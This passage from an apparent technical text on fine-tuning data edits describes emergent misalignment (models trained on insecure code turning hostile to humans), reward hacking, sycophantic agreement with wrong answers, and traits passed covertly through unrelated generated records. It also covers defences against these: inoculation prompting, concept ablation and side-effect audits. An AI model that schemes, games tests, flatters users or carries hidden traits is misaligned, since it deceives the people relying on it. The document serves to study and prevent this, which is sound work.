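Fine-tuning and the scaffold are less directly comparable than the table suggests. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 refused so many translation requests that the scaffold produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios, so the reliable scaffold results come from other models. The researchers also say the fine-tuned models ran with the surrogate-goal prompt in the situations without threats. That prompt changes behaviour by itself, so the records may not account for the whole 9%. The confidence intervals reflect variation between scenarios, but not between fine-tuning runs with different seeds.

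The target was unusually easy to state because each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart and the agent could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real conflicts are less simple. An agent might answer hostile advertisements with a positive campaign of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a rival who burns money. Researchers would have to decide what the right behaviour is in such a case before they could measure exactness.

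### The argument for exactness, premise by premise

The claim that a data edit changes a model exactly as the developer wants depends on six premises. The table compares each premise with the evidence.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The difference between D and D′ records everything the developer changed | Supported, if the training recipe stays fixed and also settles what happens to gaps left by deleted records |
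| D′ determines the wanted behaviour on every prompt that matters | Not supported in general; close to true for the threats, where each scenario had a counterpart and two possible decisions |
| Refitting produces the model that D′ defines | Supported for a distribution of models; supported for identical weights only on one GPU with a fully recorded run |
| All the models that D′ could produce behave alike | Supported for the direction of some strong effects, but not for accuracy or harmfulness scores |
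| The behaviour carries over from the records to new prompts of the same kind | Supported by 32 new scenarios with GPT-3.5, within a small measured error |
| Nothing else changes | Contradicted by the shift of about 9% in situations without threats, though the prompt may account for part of it |

The conclusion depends on all six, so these tests do not establish it. They support the narrower claim that a data edit can bring a model close to a precisely stated target on new prompts that resemble the records. For the assistant, the developer would have to state how often it should admit ignorance on each kind of question, choose a tolerance, and measure several refits on questions outside the dataset.

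## Effects beyond the edited records

A developer edits at most a few thousand records, but users can ask the refitted model anything. Generalisation is how the model behaves on prompts unlike any of its records. An edit meant to make the assistant admit when nobody knows the answer can generalise as intended, fail to generalise, or generalise too far.

| Prompt, absent from the records | Refitted assistant's response | Outcome |
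|---|---|---|
| Where is Genghis Khan buried? | Admits that nobody knows | Wanted spread |
| Where is Genghis Khan buried? | Names an invented site | Failure to spread |
| What is the capital of France? | Claims that nobody can be sure | Unwanted spread |

The loss is computed only on the records, so it can't rule out the bad outcomes. Unwanted spread is the hardest of these to anticipate. The over-refusal that appeared after safety records were rewritten is a mild case, and the 9% shift in the surrogate-goal study may be another. Both effects stayed close to the subject of the records, but unwanted spread can also reach subjects with no obvious connection to them.

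### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 records in which an assistant answers ordinary coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed hostility to humans. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's deletion experiment had the same effect.

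The effect did not appear after training on either of two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code with prompts that gave an educational reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The effect therefore depends on both the code and the prompts that come with it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1 and found a weaker effect in GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They asked each model the same eight questions 100 times, had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted any answer scoring below 50 as misaligned.

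In one experiment, the fine-tuning records contained nothing harmful and showed an assistant with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on these records still became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Because the records included no harmful examples, the models can't have become misaligned by extending such examples to new subjects.

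Tan and colleagues suggest that the records are evidence of an assistant with bad intentions, and that training shifts the model towards that character in general. A toy calculation shows how this could happen. If the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is 10 times as likely as a helpful one to give insecure code without a warning, four such records raise the odds to 10 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would provide it too, so the records leave the odds almost unchanged. This account fits both controls, although fine-tuning does not literally perform the calculation. It fits the unpopular tastes less well, because odd taste would also have to be a sign of malice. Tan and colleagues also mention a possibility from earlier work, that a general change of behaviour is a more stable solution for training to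 reach than a narrow one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated records

A trait can also spread through records with no mention of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it generate lists of random numbers. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on about 30,000 of these records. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% of the time afterwards.

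A reader would find no mention of owls in these records, so a developer could not remove the trait by searching for records that show it and deleting them. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes from the model that writes the records to the model that learns from them when the two share a base model, but generally not when their base models differ.

A short derivation shows why a shared base model helps. Suppose the writer's weights differ from the shared weights θ₀ by a small change δ. Its outputs on any prompt then differ by about Jδ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. A learner that starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the writer's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the writer's change is

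δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the learner against the writer's change, even if every prompt asks for numbers. The argument fails if the writer and learner have different base models, because δ and J then describe different sets of weights. The argument also covers only small changes to the weights. In the owl experiment, an instruction changed the writer's behaviour without changing its weights, so the argument applies only if the instruction acts like a small change to the weights.

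Tan and colleagues cite a more specific explanation, in which telling a model to love owls also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated tokens, because it represents them similarly to the "owl" token. Those tokens then appear more often in the lists of numbers it writes. Under either explanation, a developer who uses a language model to write the invented records should consider that model's other traits, especially if it shares a base model with the one being trained.

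### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting limits unwanted spread by editing only the prompts. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and omits the request when using the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) and Tan and colleagues developed the method independently and published it under the same name in October 2025.

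Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses school mathematics problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The developer wants the model to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish, although none of the records has a capitalised answer in another language.

| Stage | Instruction | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Ana has 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left? | QUEDAN 7 HUEVOS. |
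| Inoculated training | You always speak in Spanish. | Ana has 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left? | QUEDAN 7 HUEVOS. |
| Use | None | Any new question | Wanted: English, in capitals |

The instruction matters because of the slope of the loss: training raises a recorded token's score in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. Without the instruction, the model might start a response in Spanish with a probability of 0.05, so the increase is proportional to 0.95. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the increase is proportional to only 0.1. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn them from the records.

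The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these records and tested it on 100 general questions from another dataset. Without inoculation, it answered in Spanish and in capitals. After inoculation against Spanish, it almost never used Spanish and still often used capitals, though somewhat less than without inoculation. When the researchers inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

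The results below are from a smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, after one pass of fine-tuning on 2,000 records. Each figure is the share of responses that showed one trait without the other.

| Training | Instruction at test time | English, in capitals | Spanish, without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | You are a helpful assistant. | 1% | 3% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | You are a helpful assistant. | 35% | 4% |
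| Inoculated against capitals | You are a helpful assistant. | 0% | 100% |
| No inoculation | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Adding two words to the test instruction raised the share of English responses in capitals from 35% to 75%, so a single test prompt gives a poor estimate of how well inoculation worked.

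An instruction limits the spread of a trained behaviour through what the model already associates with that instruction. The researchers first trained the Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German responses with the Alice instruction, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, training with the same instruction made the model answer in German as Bob too. In a similar test with capitals and Spanish, the learned association with Spanish worked about as well as a direct instruction, but the one with capitals was weaker.

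#### Inoculation against emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts of three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Misaligned answers became rare with all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, they still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. This is useful when the narrow behaviour is wanted, but an instruction about general malice does not stop a model from learning the specific fault in the records.

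The educational records from the original study may work the same way, because a request for insecure code explains the insecure response. When Tan and colleagues told models trained on those records that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, some misalignment returned. The base model showed no misalignment under the same instruction, so the instruction alone did not cause it.

An instruction's effect depends on its exact wording. Instructions containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated the misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect. A harmless instruction that closely matched an effective one but didn't mention flawed code did not work. In the owl experiment, even an instruction to hate owls stopped the model from learning a preference for owls, while an instruction to love birds did not. This suggests that the numbers had carried something tied to the token "owl"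 more than a general fondness for birds.

Inoculation also hides a trait more than it removes it. Telling the inoculated models to be evil brought the misalignment back easily, and telling them that they write secure code brought it back to some extent.

#### Four tests of whether the wanted skill survives

Wichers and colleagues chose records that teach a useful skill together with a fault, and measured both the skill and the fault. In most experiments, they repeated the training at least five times with different seeds. As a baseline, they trained models on unchanged prompts and added an instruction against the fault only at test time.

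| Model | Records | Fault | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Python solutions that return the one answer a visible test expects | Passing that test but failing others | All four instructions beat the baseline, and two left the model solving more problems than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that score 3 or 4 if they mention ambience, and 0 to 2 otherwise | Using ambience to judge a review | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
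| Gemma 2B | Answers that praise a user whose solution is always right | Confirming wrong solutions | Most instructions that called the user's solution correct reduced the fault, often with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen2-7B base | 24,000 Reddit replies, both persuasive and toxic | Harassing language | Four of five instructions beat the baseline and slightly improved persuasiveness |

The coding result is the most striking, because none of the records contained a proper solution. The model could still use them to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request. Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as avoiding C#, worked much worse than instructions to write code only for the visible test.

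Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for these results. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait under instruction C. C₀ is the ordinary prompt, Cₛ the inoculation instruction, M₀ the model before training, M′ the model trained under Cₛ, and T* the level of the trait that the records reward. If training reaches T* under Cₛ, the trait changes by T* − T(M₀, Cₛ) there. A fraction k of that change carries over to the ordinary prompt:

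T(M′, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k × (T* − T(M₀, Cₛ))

For example, suppose every record shows cheating, the model cheats 5% of the time under the ordinary prompt before training, and k is 0.8. If the instruction has no effect before training, training raises that rate by 0.8 × 95 = 76 points, to 81%. If the instruction makes the model cheat 70% of the time before training, the rise is only 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, to 29%.

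The formula suggests choosing the instruction that brings out the fault most strongly before training, which a developer can measure without retraining the model. Across the instructions tested, this measure's correlation with the success of inoculation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for the confirmation of wrong solutions. It was also 0.57 in a version of the coding test with Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model. But no instruction made Qwen2 cheat before training, and inoculation still worked with some of them. The formula can't explain this unless k also differs between instructions.

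Small changes in wording also had large effects. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong solutions. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to show the fault when prompted to. Wichers and colleagues also report that longer training can weaken the protection, possibly because the model's interpretation of the instruction changes.

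### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

If every record has the same instruction, the dataset doesn't show how the model should behave without it. The model may then tie everything it learns to the instruction, including the wanted trait, which corresponds to a low k in the formula. If the records would raise a useful skill by 50 points with the instruction, they would raise it by 40 points without the instruction when k is 0.8, but by only 10 when k is 0.2. The unwanted trait also looks weaker at test time, but only because training as a whole has had less effect.

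Replications of seven published set-ups, with a single seed for each result, partly support this objection. In six of them, a fixed inoculation instruction weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some traits in several set-ups, though not in the one with Spanish and capitals. Some of inoculation's success is therefore probably due simply to the difference between the training and test prompts. This difference can't explain all of it, however, because unrelated instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

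A related problem arises when the instruction describes exactly what the records do. If the records give bad medical advice and the instruction asks for it, the model may already predict the records accurately before training. The gradients are then small, and the model learns little.

#### Rephrased instructions

One response is to vary the wording of the accompanying text so that no single version appears in every record. In the replications, using thousands of rephrasings usually restored at least part of the wanted trait. In one set-up, where the records were in French and partly in capitals, the French returned without the capitals. In most others, the unwanted trait returned too, which is a poor result if the aim was to suppress it.

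#### Inoculating only some of the records

Another response is to add the instruction only to records that show the unwanted trait. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers without the instruction, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish records, it reliably answered in French.

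The method is harder to apply when nearly all the records mix good and bad traits. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which 95% of the records showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They call their method stratified inoculation prompting:

1. Find the records that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
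2. Give these safe records varied prompts that do not request it, including neutral ones, irrelevant ones and ones that forbid it.
3. Add the inoculation instruction to all the other records.
4. Repeat the safe records until they fill 25% of the places in training.

For a dataset of the assistant's size, this means that 500 safe records fill 2,500 of 10,000 places, so each appears five times.

The researchers tested the method on five pairs of traits, with three seeds for each pair. They measured leakage, which is how often the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't request it, including some that share words or structure with the inoculation instruction. Ordinary inoculation produced substantial leakage. The stratified version reduced leakage to about the level of a model trained only on safe records, and kept more of the wanted trait.

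Even a single neutral prompt on the safe records restored much of the wanted trait, but varied prompts reduced leakage further. Repeating the safe records also reduced leakage but did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait. Reliably strengthening it required more distinct safe records.

In two of the five pairs, the unwanted trait was harmful advice, so the researchers also used 48 questions to test for emergent misalignment. Ordinary inoculation reduced the misalignment, and stratified inoculation reduced it further. For dangerous advice about extreme sports, the rate fell almost to its level before fine-tuning. The improvement was smaller for risky financial advice.

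Mistakenly treating bad records as safe quickly increased leakage, while mistakenly inoculating safe records did little harm. This was true even though the second mistake affected three times as many places in training at the same error rate, because inoculated records filled 75% of the places. It therefore makes sense to inoculate any record whose status is uncertain.

The assistant's developer could use this method on records that explain things well but sometimes make up an answer. Records with well-established answers would keep their ordinary prompts, and the rest would carry an instruction to invent something plausible when the answer is unknown. That exact instruction would still bring out invented answers, so it would become a marker for them even if the developer didn't want one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened such a link by also pairing the instruction with some safe responses.

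#### Inoculation adapters

A third response is to replace the instruction in the prompt with a frozen LoRA that is used during fine-tuning. This method, called inoculation adapters, was introduced in 2026. The prompts can then be the same in training and in use, so the learned behaviour cannot depend on added text. According to Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the trait shows up less than with inoculation prompting when the prompt does not request it. Inoculation adapters require access to the model's weights, while inoculation prompting works even through a commercial fine-tuning service such as the one Tan and colleagues used for GPT-4.1.

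### Changing the training without changing the records

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves both the prompts and the responses unchanged. The developer first finds a direction in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the training program removes that direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

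where v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the concept. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model can't use the removed direction to fit the records, so training has to fit them in other ways. When the developer uses the finished model, the removal stops. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this cut misaligned answers after training on insecure code by a factor of about ten, without making the model worse at the training task.

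An inoculation instruction supplies the unwanted trait during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it, whereas ablation removes the concept so that the model can't learn to rely on it. Both methods require the developer to know what to suppress. Describing a suspected trait in an instruction is easier than finding its direction in the model's activations, but an instruction may fail because of its wording, and ablation avoids that risk.

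Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place inoculation in a broader family of methods that "explain away" a concept. They study preference training, in which the records pair a preferred response with a rejected one. The best model π* for a reward r then satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. If the reward contains a term for an unwanted concept, the developer can subtract that term, delete the records that contain the concept, or use a prompt or activation steering during training to make the concept more likely in π₀. In each case, the reward no longer pushes the model to learn the concept.

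To compare these options, the researchers planted a trait such as overconfidence or formality in 5% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Inoculation, steering and a corrected reward all substantially reduced the planted traits. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread through a response. Rosser and Lee found much the same when they deleted whole records.

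### Finding side effects that nobody listed

All these methods require the developer to name the unwanted trait in advance. Few people would have predicted that out-of-tune recorder solos could make a model misaligned, so a developer also needs ways to look for side effects they haven't anticipated.

Developers can do part of the search before training. Bhalla and colleagues break the model's activations into many features, which usually correspond to recognisable concepts, and test which features differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses. In Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, they found signs that training on it would weaken safeguards, and a model trained on it did become easier to manipulate into harmful answers. The method needs pairs of responses, so for supervised fine-tuning the developer could compare the original and edited responses to the same prompts.

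Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare the models themselves, before and after a change:

1. Group a large set of prompts by subject, and have both models answer them freely.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and have it describe how the two models differ.
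3. Give that description to another language model, which scores new answers from the group by which of the two models they seem to come from, without being told.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain.

With many descriptions to test, some would pass by luck. The researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below about 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of descriptions. It then accepts every description up to that rank. If 10 out of 50 pass, for instance, the tenth p-value must be no more than 0.01.

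To check that the method finds real differences, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and left the other unchanged. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the persona, even though the researchers looked only at groups of prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of those groups revealed the persona. An instruction may change behaviour more evenly than fine-tuning does, so side effects of a refit could be harder to find.

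They then audited three real changes: fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a direct edit of ten facts in a model's weights, and fine-tuning to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs of the audit.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Reasoning | Ten edited facts | Forgetting Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
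| Openings about people and groups | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

As expected, the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning worked through problems step by step. It also rejected harm more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. The researchers think the model picked up these habits from DeepSeek's reasoning, because DeepSeek had been trained extensively on human feedback.

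The model with ten edited facts often changed the subject to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and sometimes described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test that only compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change in this model's personality, so the developer would have missed the problem without reading longer answers.

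The audit's findings for the Harry Potter model depended heavily on the choice of prompts. It found nothing with questions about personality, but with openings about people it found that the model more often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong. The difference was small, as measured by AUC, the chance that the scores correctly rank a random answer from each model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average for these descriptions was 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the reasoning model on the same prompts.

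The 200 descriptions cost about $18 in total, or about $0.09 each, which most developers can afford. But the audit is based on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. A description may also combine several differences and be accepted even if parts of it are inaccurate.

Pope and colleagues audited one finished model for each change, so their three runs repeat only the audit, not the training. The Greek reasoning experiments showed that changing the seed alone can noticeably change a model. The assistant's developer should therefore also fine-tune two models on the unedited dataset, changing only the seed, and compare them in the same audit. If one is more hesitant about settled facts than the other, the edit may not be what made the edited assistant more hesitant.

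## The cost of refitting after each change

A developer can correct the record about Alexander's tomb in a minute, but the assistant will keep naming the Nabi Daniel Mosque until the developer refits the model and deploys the new version. A change to the system prompt, by contrast, takes effect with the next request. The table lists the work in one round of refitting for a developer who adds 500 invented records to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

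| Step | Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Write and check 500 records at two minutes each | 17 hours of staff time |
| Fit | Train on 50 million tokens | 1.7 GPU-hours |
| Evaluation | Test the target behaviour and general abilities, then look for side effects | $18 for an audit like Pope and colleagues', plus the other tests |
| Redeployment | Load the new weights, move users over, keep the old version ready | Mostly staff time |

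Evaluation is the easiest step to skip, but skipping it can cause serious problems later. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, but this was discovered only after deployment.

### Estimating the compute

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

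C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens that the model processes, counting every pass over the data. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradients takes about four more, because the program has to work out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. Prompt tokens count towards T even when they don't count towards the loss.

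The next table assumes a price of $3 per GPU-hour and a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, which is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. Actual prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract.

| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 | $5 |
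| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 292 | $875 |
| 1,024 fits of the smaller model | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,707 | $5,120 |

Five training passes over the assistant's 10,000 records would total 50 million tokens if the records averaged 1,000 tokens each. Most are much shorter, so the real total would probably be lower.

Real runs can take far longer than the rule predicts. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 360,000 short factual statements in 2 to 2.5 hours on 8 GPUs, which is 16 to 20 GPU-hours. At 20 tokens per statement, the rule predicts 0.18 GPU-hours for one pass, about 100 times less. Several passes, slower GPUs and the inefficiency of training on very short records could explain the difference. A developer should time a short run before relying on the rule.

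### Testing combinations of edits

A developer with ten candidate edits may want to know which to keep. Testing each one separately could mislead, because records interact. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes both redundancy between records and lessons that a model can learn only from several records together. Testing every on-off combination of ten edits takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fits, and each further edit doubles the number.

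The developer can learn each edit's average effect from far fewer runs. In a balanced set of 64 combinations, each edit is present in 32 and absent from 32, so the same 64 runs test all ten edits and take about 107 GPU-hours. If the edits don't interact strongly and the spread between seeds is the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, 32 runs on each side are enough to detect an effect of about 3.6 points. Testing the edits one at a time with the same precision would take 32 runs on each of 11 datasets, or 587 GPU-hours.

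### Cheaper ways to refit

#### Restarting from a checkpoint

Editing records doesn't change the part of a training run before the first edited record, so the developer can restart from the last checkpoint before that record. If k edited records are scattered at random through a single pass, the first comes on average about 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so restarting saves about half the run for one edited record, 9% for ten, and 0.2% for 500. With three passes, these savings are a third as large, because the first pass already includes every record.

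The developer could put the records most likely to change at the end of the run, but training order also affects what a model learns, so this may change the model's behaviour. Checkpoints also need storage: for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam, each one takes 96 GB to hold the weights and two running averages at 4 bytes per number.

#### Continuing from the tuned model

If the developer has changed 200 of the 10,000 records, training the already tuned model on only those 200 takes about 2% of the compute of a refit with the same number of passes. The result is not an exact refit on D′, because it depends on the order of past edits and the old versions of the records have already influenced the weights. The new training can also overwrite what the model learned from the other 9,800 records.

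#### Training only an adapter

When the base model's weights stay fixed, the program doesn't need to compute gradients for them, although it still has to pass gradients through the layers to reach the adapter. This reduces the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about four, so the smaller fit takes 1.1 GPU-hours instead of 1.7. The saving in memory is greater, because the optimizer stores its averages only for the adapter's weights.

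Training an adapter may be slightly less effective than full fine-tuning. Gangadhar and Stratos tested 10,000 factual edits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got an overall score of 85.4 with LoRA and 86.9 with full fine-tuning. Most of the difference came from reworded prompts, where LoRA scored 86.5 and full fine-tuning scored 91.2.

#### Refitting one part of the data

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues published SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method for deleting data on request. The developer splits the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Deleting a record requires refitting only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a checkpoint before each slice, so refitting can start from the checkpoint before the slice that contained the deleted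 record.

With ten equal shards, retraining after deleting one of the assistant's records would take at most a tenth of the usual compute. But ten random deletions would affect 6.5 shards on average, and most of the saving would disappear. Each model also learns from only 1,000 records, and all ten have to run to answer a request. Combining their answers is simple when they choose between a few labels, but harder when they write text.

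SISA suits deletion better than teaching new behaviour. If the developer puts all 500 invented records in one shard, only one of the ten models learns from them, and the other nine can outvote it. Spreading the records across all the shards avoids this problem but requires refitting every model.

#### Smaller models and less frequent refits

The developer can also try an edit on a smaller model first. Ye and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, and tested candidates on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Many of the datasets they found had the same side effects on larger models and on models from other families. Testing on a small model can therefore reveal side effects early, but the results don't always carry over, so the developer still has to test the edit on the model that users will get.

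If changes arrive often, the developer can collect them and refit once. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) proposes this for adapters shared by many facts, to avoid frequent, resource-intensive updates. However, each correction then has to wait for the next refit.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Reading the records takes the least compute of any way to predict their effect. Ye and colleagues tested this on 64 datasets whose effects varied in how surprising they were. Machine learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that a dataset would cause in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%, though larger models were not reliably better. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so people may do better on everyday edits. Even so, a developer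 who reads the records and finds nothing suspicious has only weak evidence that they are safe.

#### Differentiating through the whole run

Schioppa and colleagues showed that ordinary influence functions lose accuracy because small early changes grow during training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this by differentiating through every step of the run. They treat the final measurement f, such as the loss on a test prompt, as a function of the records' weights w₁, …, w_n, which all start at 1. Near that point,

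f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i) × (w_i − 1)

Deleting record i sets its weight w_i to 0, so the predicted change in f is −∂f/∂w_i. If the derivatives for two records are 0.02 and −0.005, deleting both should change f by −0.015.

To find the derivatives, the program works backwards from the last training step. At each step it loads that step's model and optimizer state, calculates how the weight of each record in the batch affected the final measurement through that step, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. The sum over all the steps gives the exact derivative, without the inverse Hessian that makes ordinary influence functions difficult to compute.

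Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by repeatedly retraining a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with LoRA, each time leaving out a random 1% of the records. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC, the approximation that Luo et al. and Rosser and Lee used to rank records, did no better than guessing on this test. MAGIC was less accurate when 20% of the records were left out, because it is a linear approximation.

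The method predicts the outcome for one seed and one record order, so the developer has to repeat it with several seeds to predict the average effect. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in a record's weight changes the result only slightly. Some standard training recipes have to be changed to meet this requirement.

MAGIC predicts the effect of changing a record's weight, whereas the most effective edits in earlier experiments rewrote responses. The formula could be applied to a rewrite by treating it as deleting the old record and adding a new one whose weight starts at 0. Ilyas and Engstrom tested only random deletions, so how accurate this prediction would be is unknown.

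#### When a prediction costs less than a refit

Predicting one measurement with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the assistant, that is about 5 to 8 GPU-hours, so refitting takes less compute when a developer is considering only one edit. But the same set of derivatives can be used to predict the effect of any deletion. A developer could use it to rank all 1,024 combinations of ten small deletions with less than 1% of the compute needed to fit a model for each combination.

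The measurement can be an average over many prompts, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Predicting the result for each prompt separately takes much more computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by measuring a limited number of weighted combinations of prompts and estimating each prompt's derivatives from what the prompt has in common with those combinations.

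The test used a 92-million-parameter model and 2,048 fine-tuning records, with a separate prediction for each of 500 prompts. A replay is one backward run through training. The correlations are for removing a random 1% of the records.

| Replays | Correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 500, one for each prompt | 0.995 |

Each replay takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 100 replays take as much as 300 to 500 refits. Chen and colleagues trained 300 models at each removal rate to check their predictions, which would have taken about as much compute as making the predictions. The method makes sense only when there are many more than a few hundred candidate edits.

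#### Learning from earlier runs

Guu and colleagues tried a different approach in 2023. They trained a simulator on records of past training runs, then used it to predict the loss on a test example after each step of a new run:

L_t = α × L_t₋₁ + β

The values of α and β depend on the records in that step's batch. Suppose two records each have α = 0.5 and β = 0. If the loss starts at 100, the first reduces it by 50 and the second by only 25, because the model has already learned part of the same thing from the first. MAGIC's formula can't represent this interaction, because it adds the records' effects together.

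The simulator runs in milliseconds, and its predictions correlated with the final losses about twice as well as those of earlier methods. But fitting it requires at least about two training steps per record, and Guu and colleagues found that 20 to 60 were more than enough. At 100 records per step, even the minimum for the assistant's dataset is 20,000 steps, or 200 passes through the data. The simulator also covers only one test example at a time and can't predict the effect of a record that wasn't in the runs used to fit it. It therefore suits a developer who already has logs from many runs on the same records.

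### Fine-tuning on one fact after another

Continuing to train an already tuned model takes little enough compute to do after every edit, so the main question is how much of its earlier learning the model loses. Most of the evidence comes from model editing, where researchers change individual facts, for example by teaching a model that TextEdit is a Nintendo product. These researchers long considered ordinary fine-tuning weaker than specialised methods that edit the weights directly.

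Gangadhar and Stratos challenged this view in 2024. They made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured whether it learned the new facts, applied them to reworded prompts and kept other facts unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three results, so a low result on any of them lowers it sharply. ZsRE and CounterFact are standard sets of factual edits, and MEMIT is a specialised method for making many edits at once.

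| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 |
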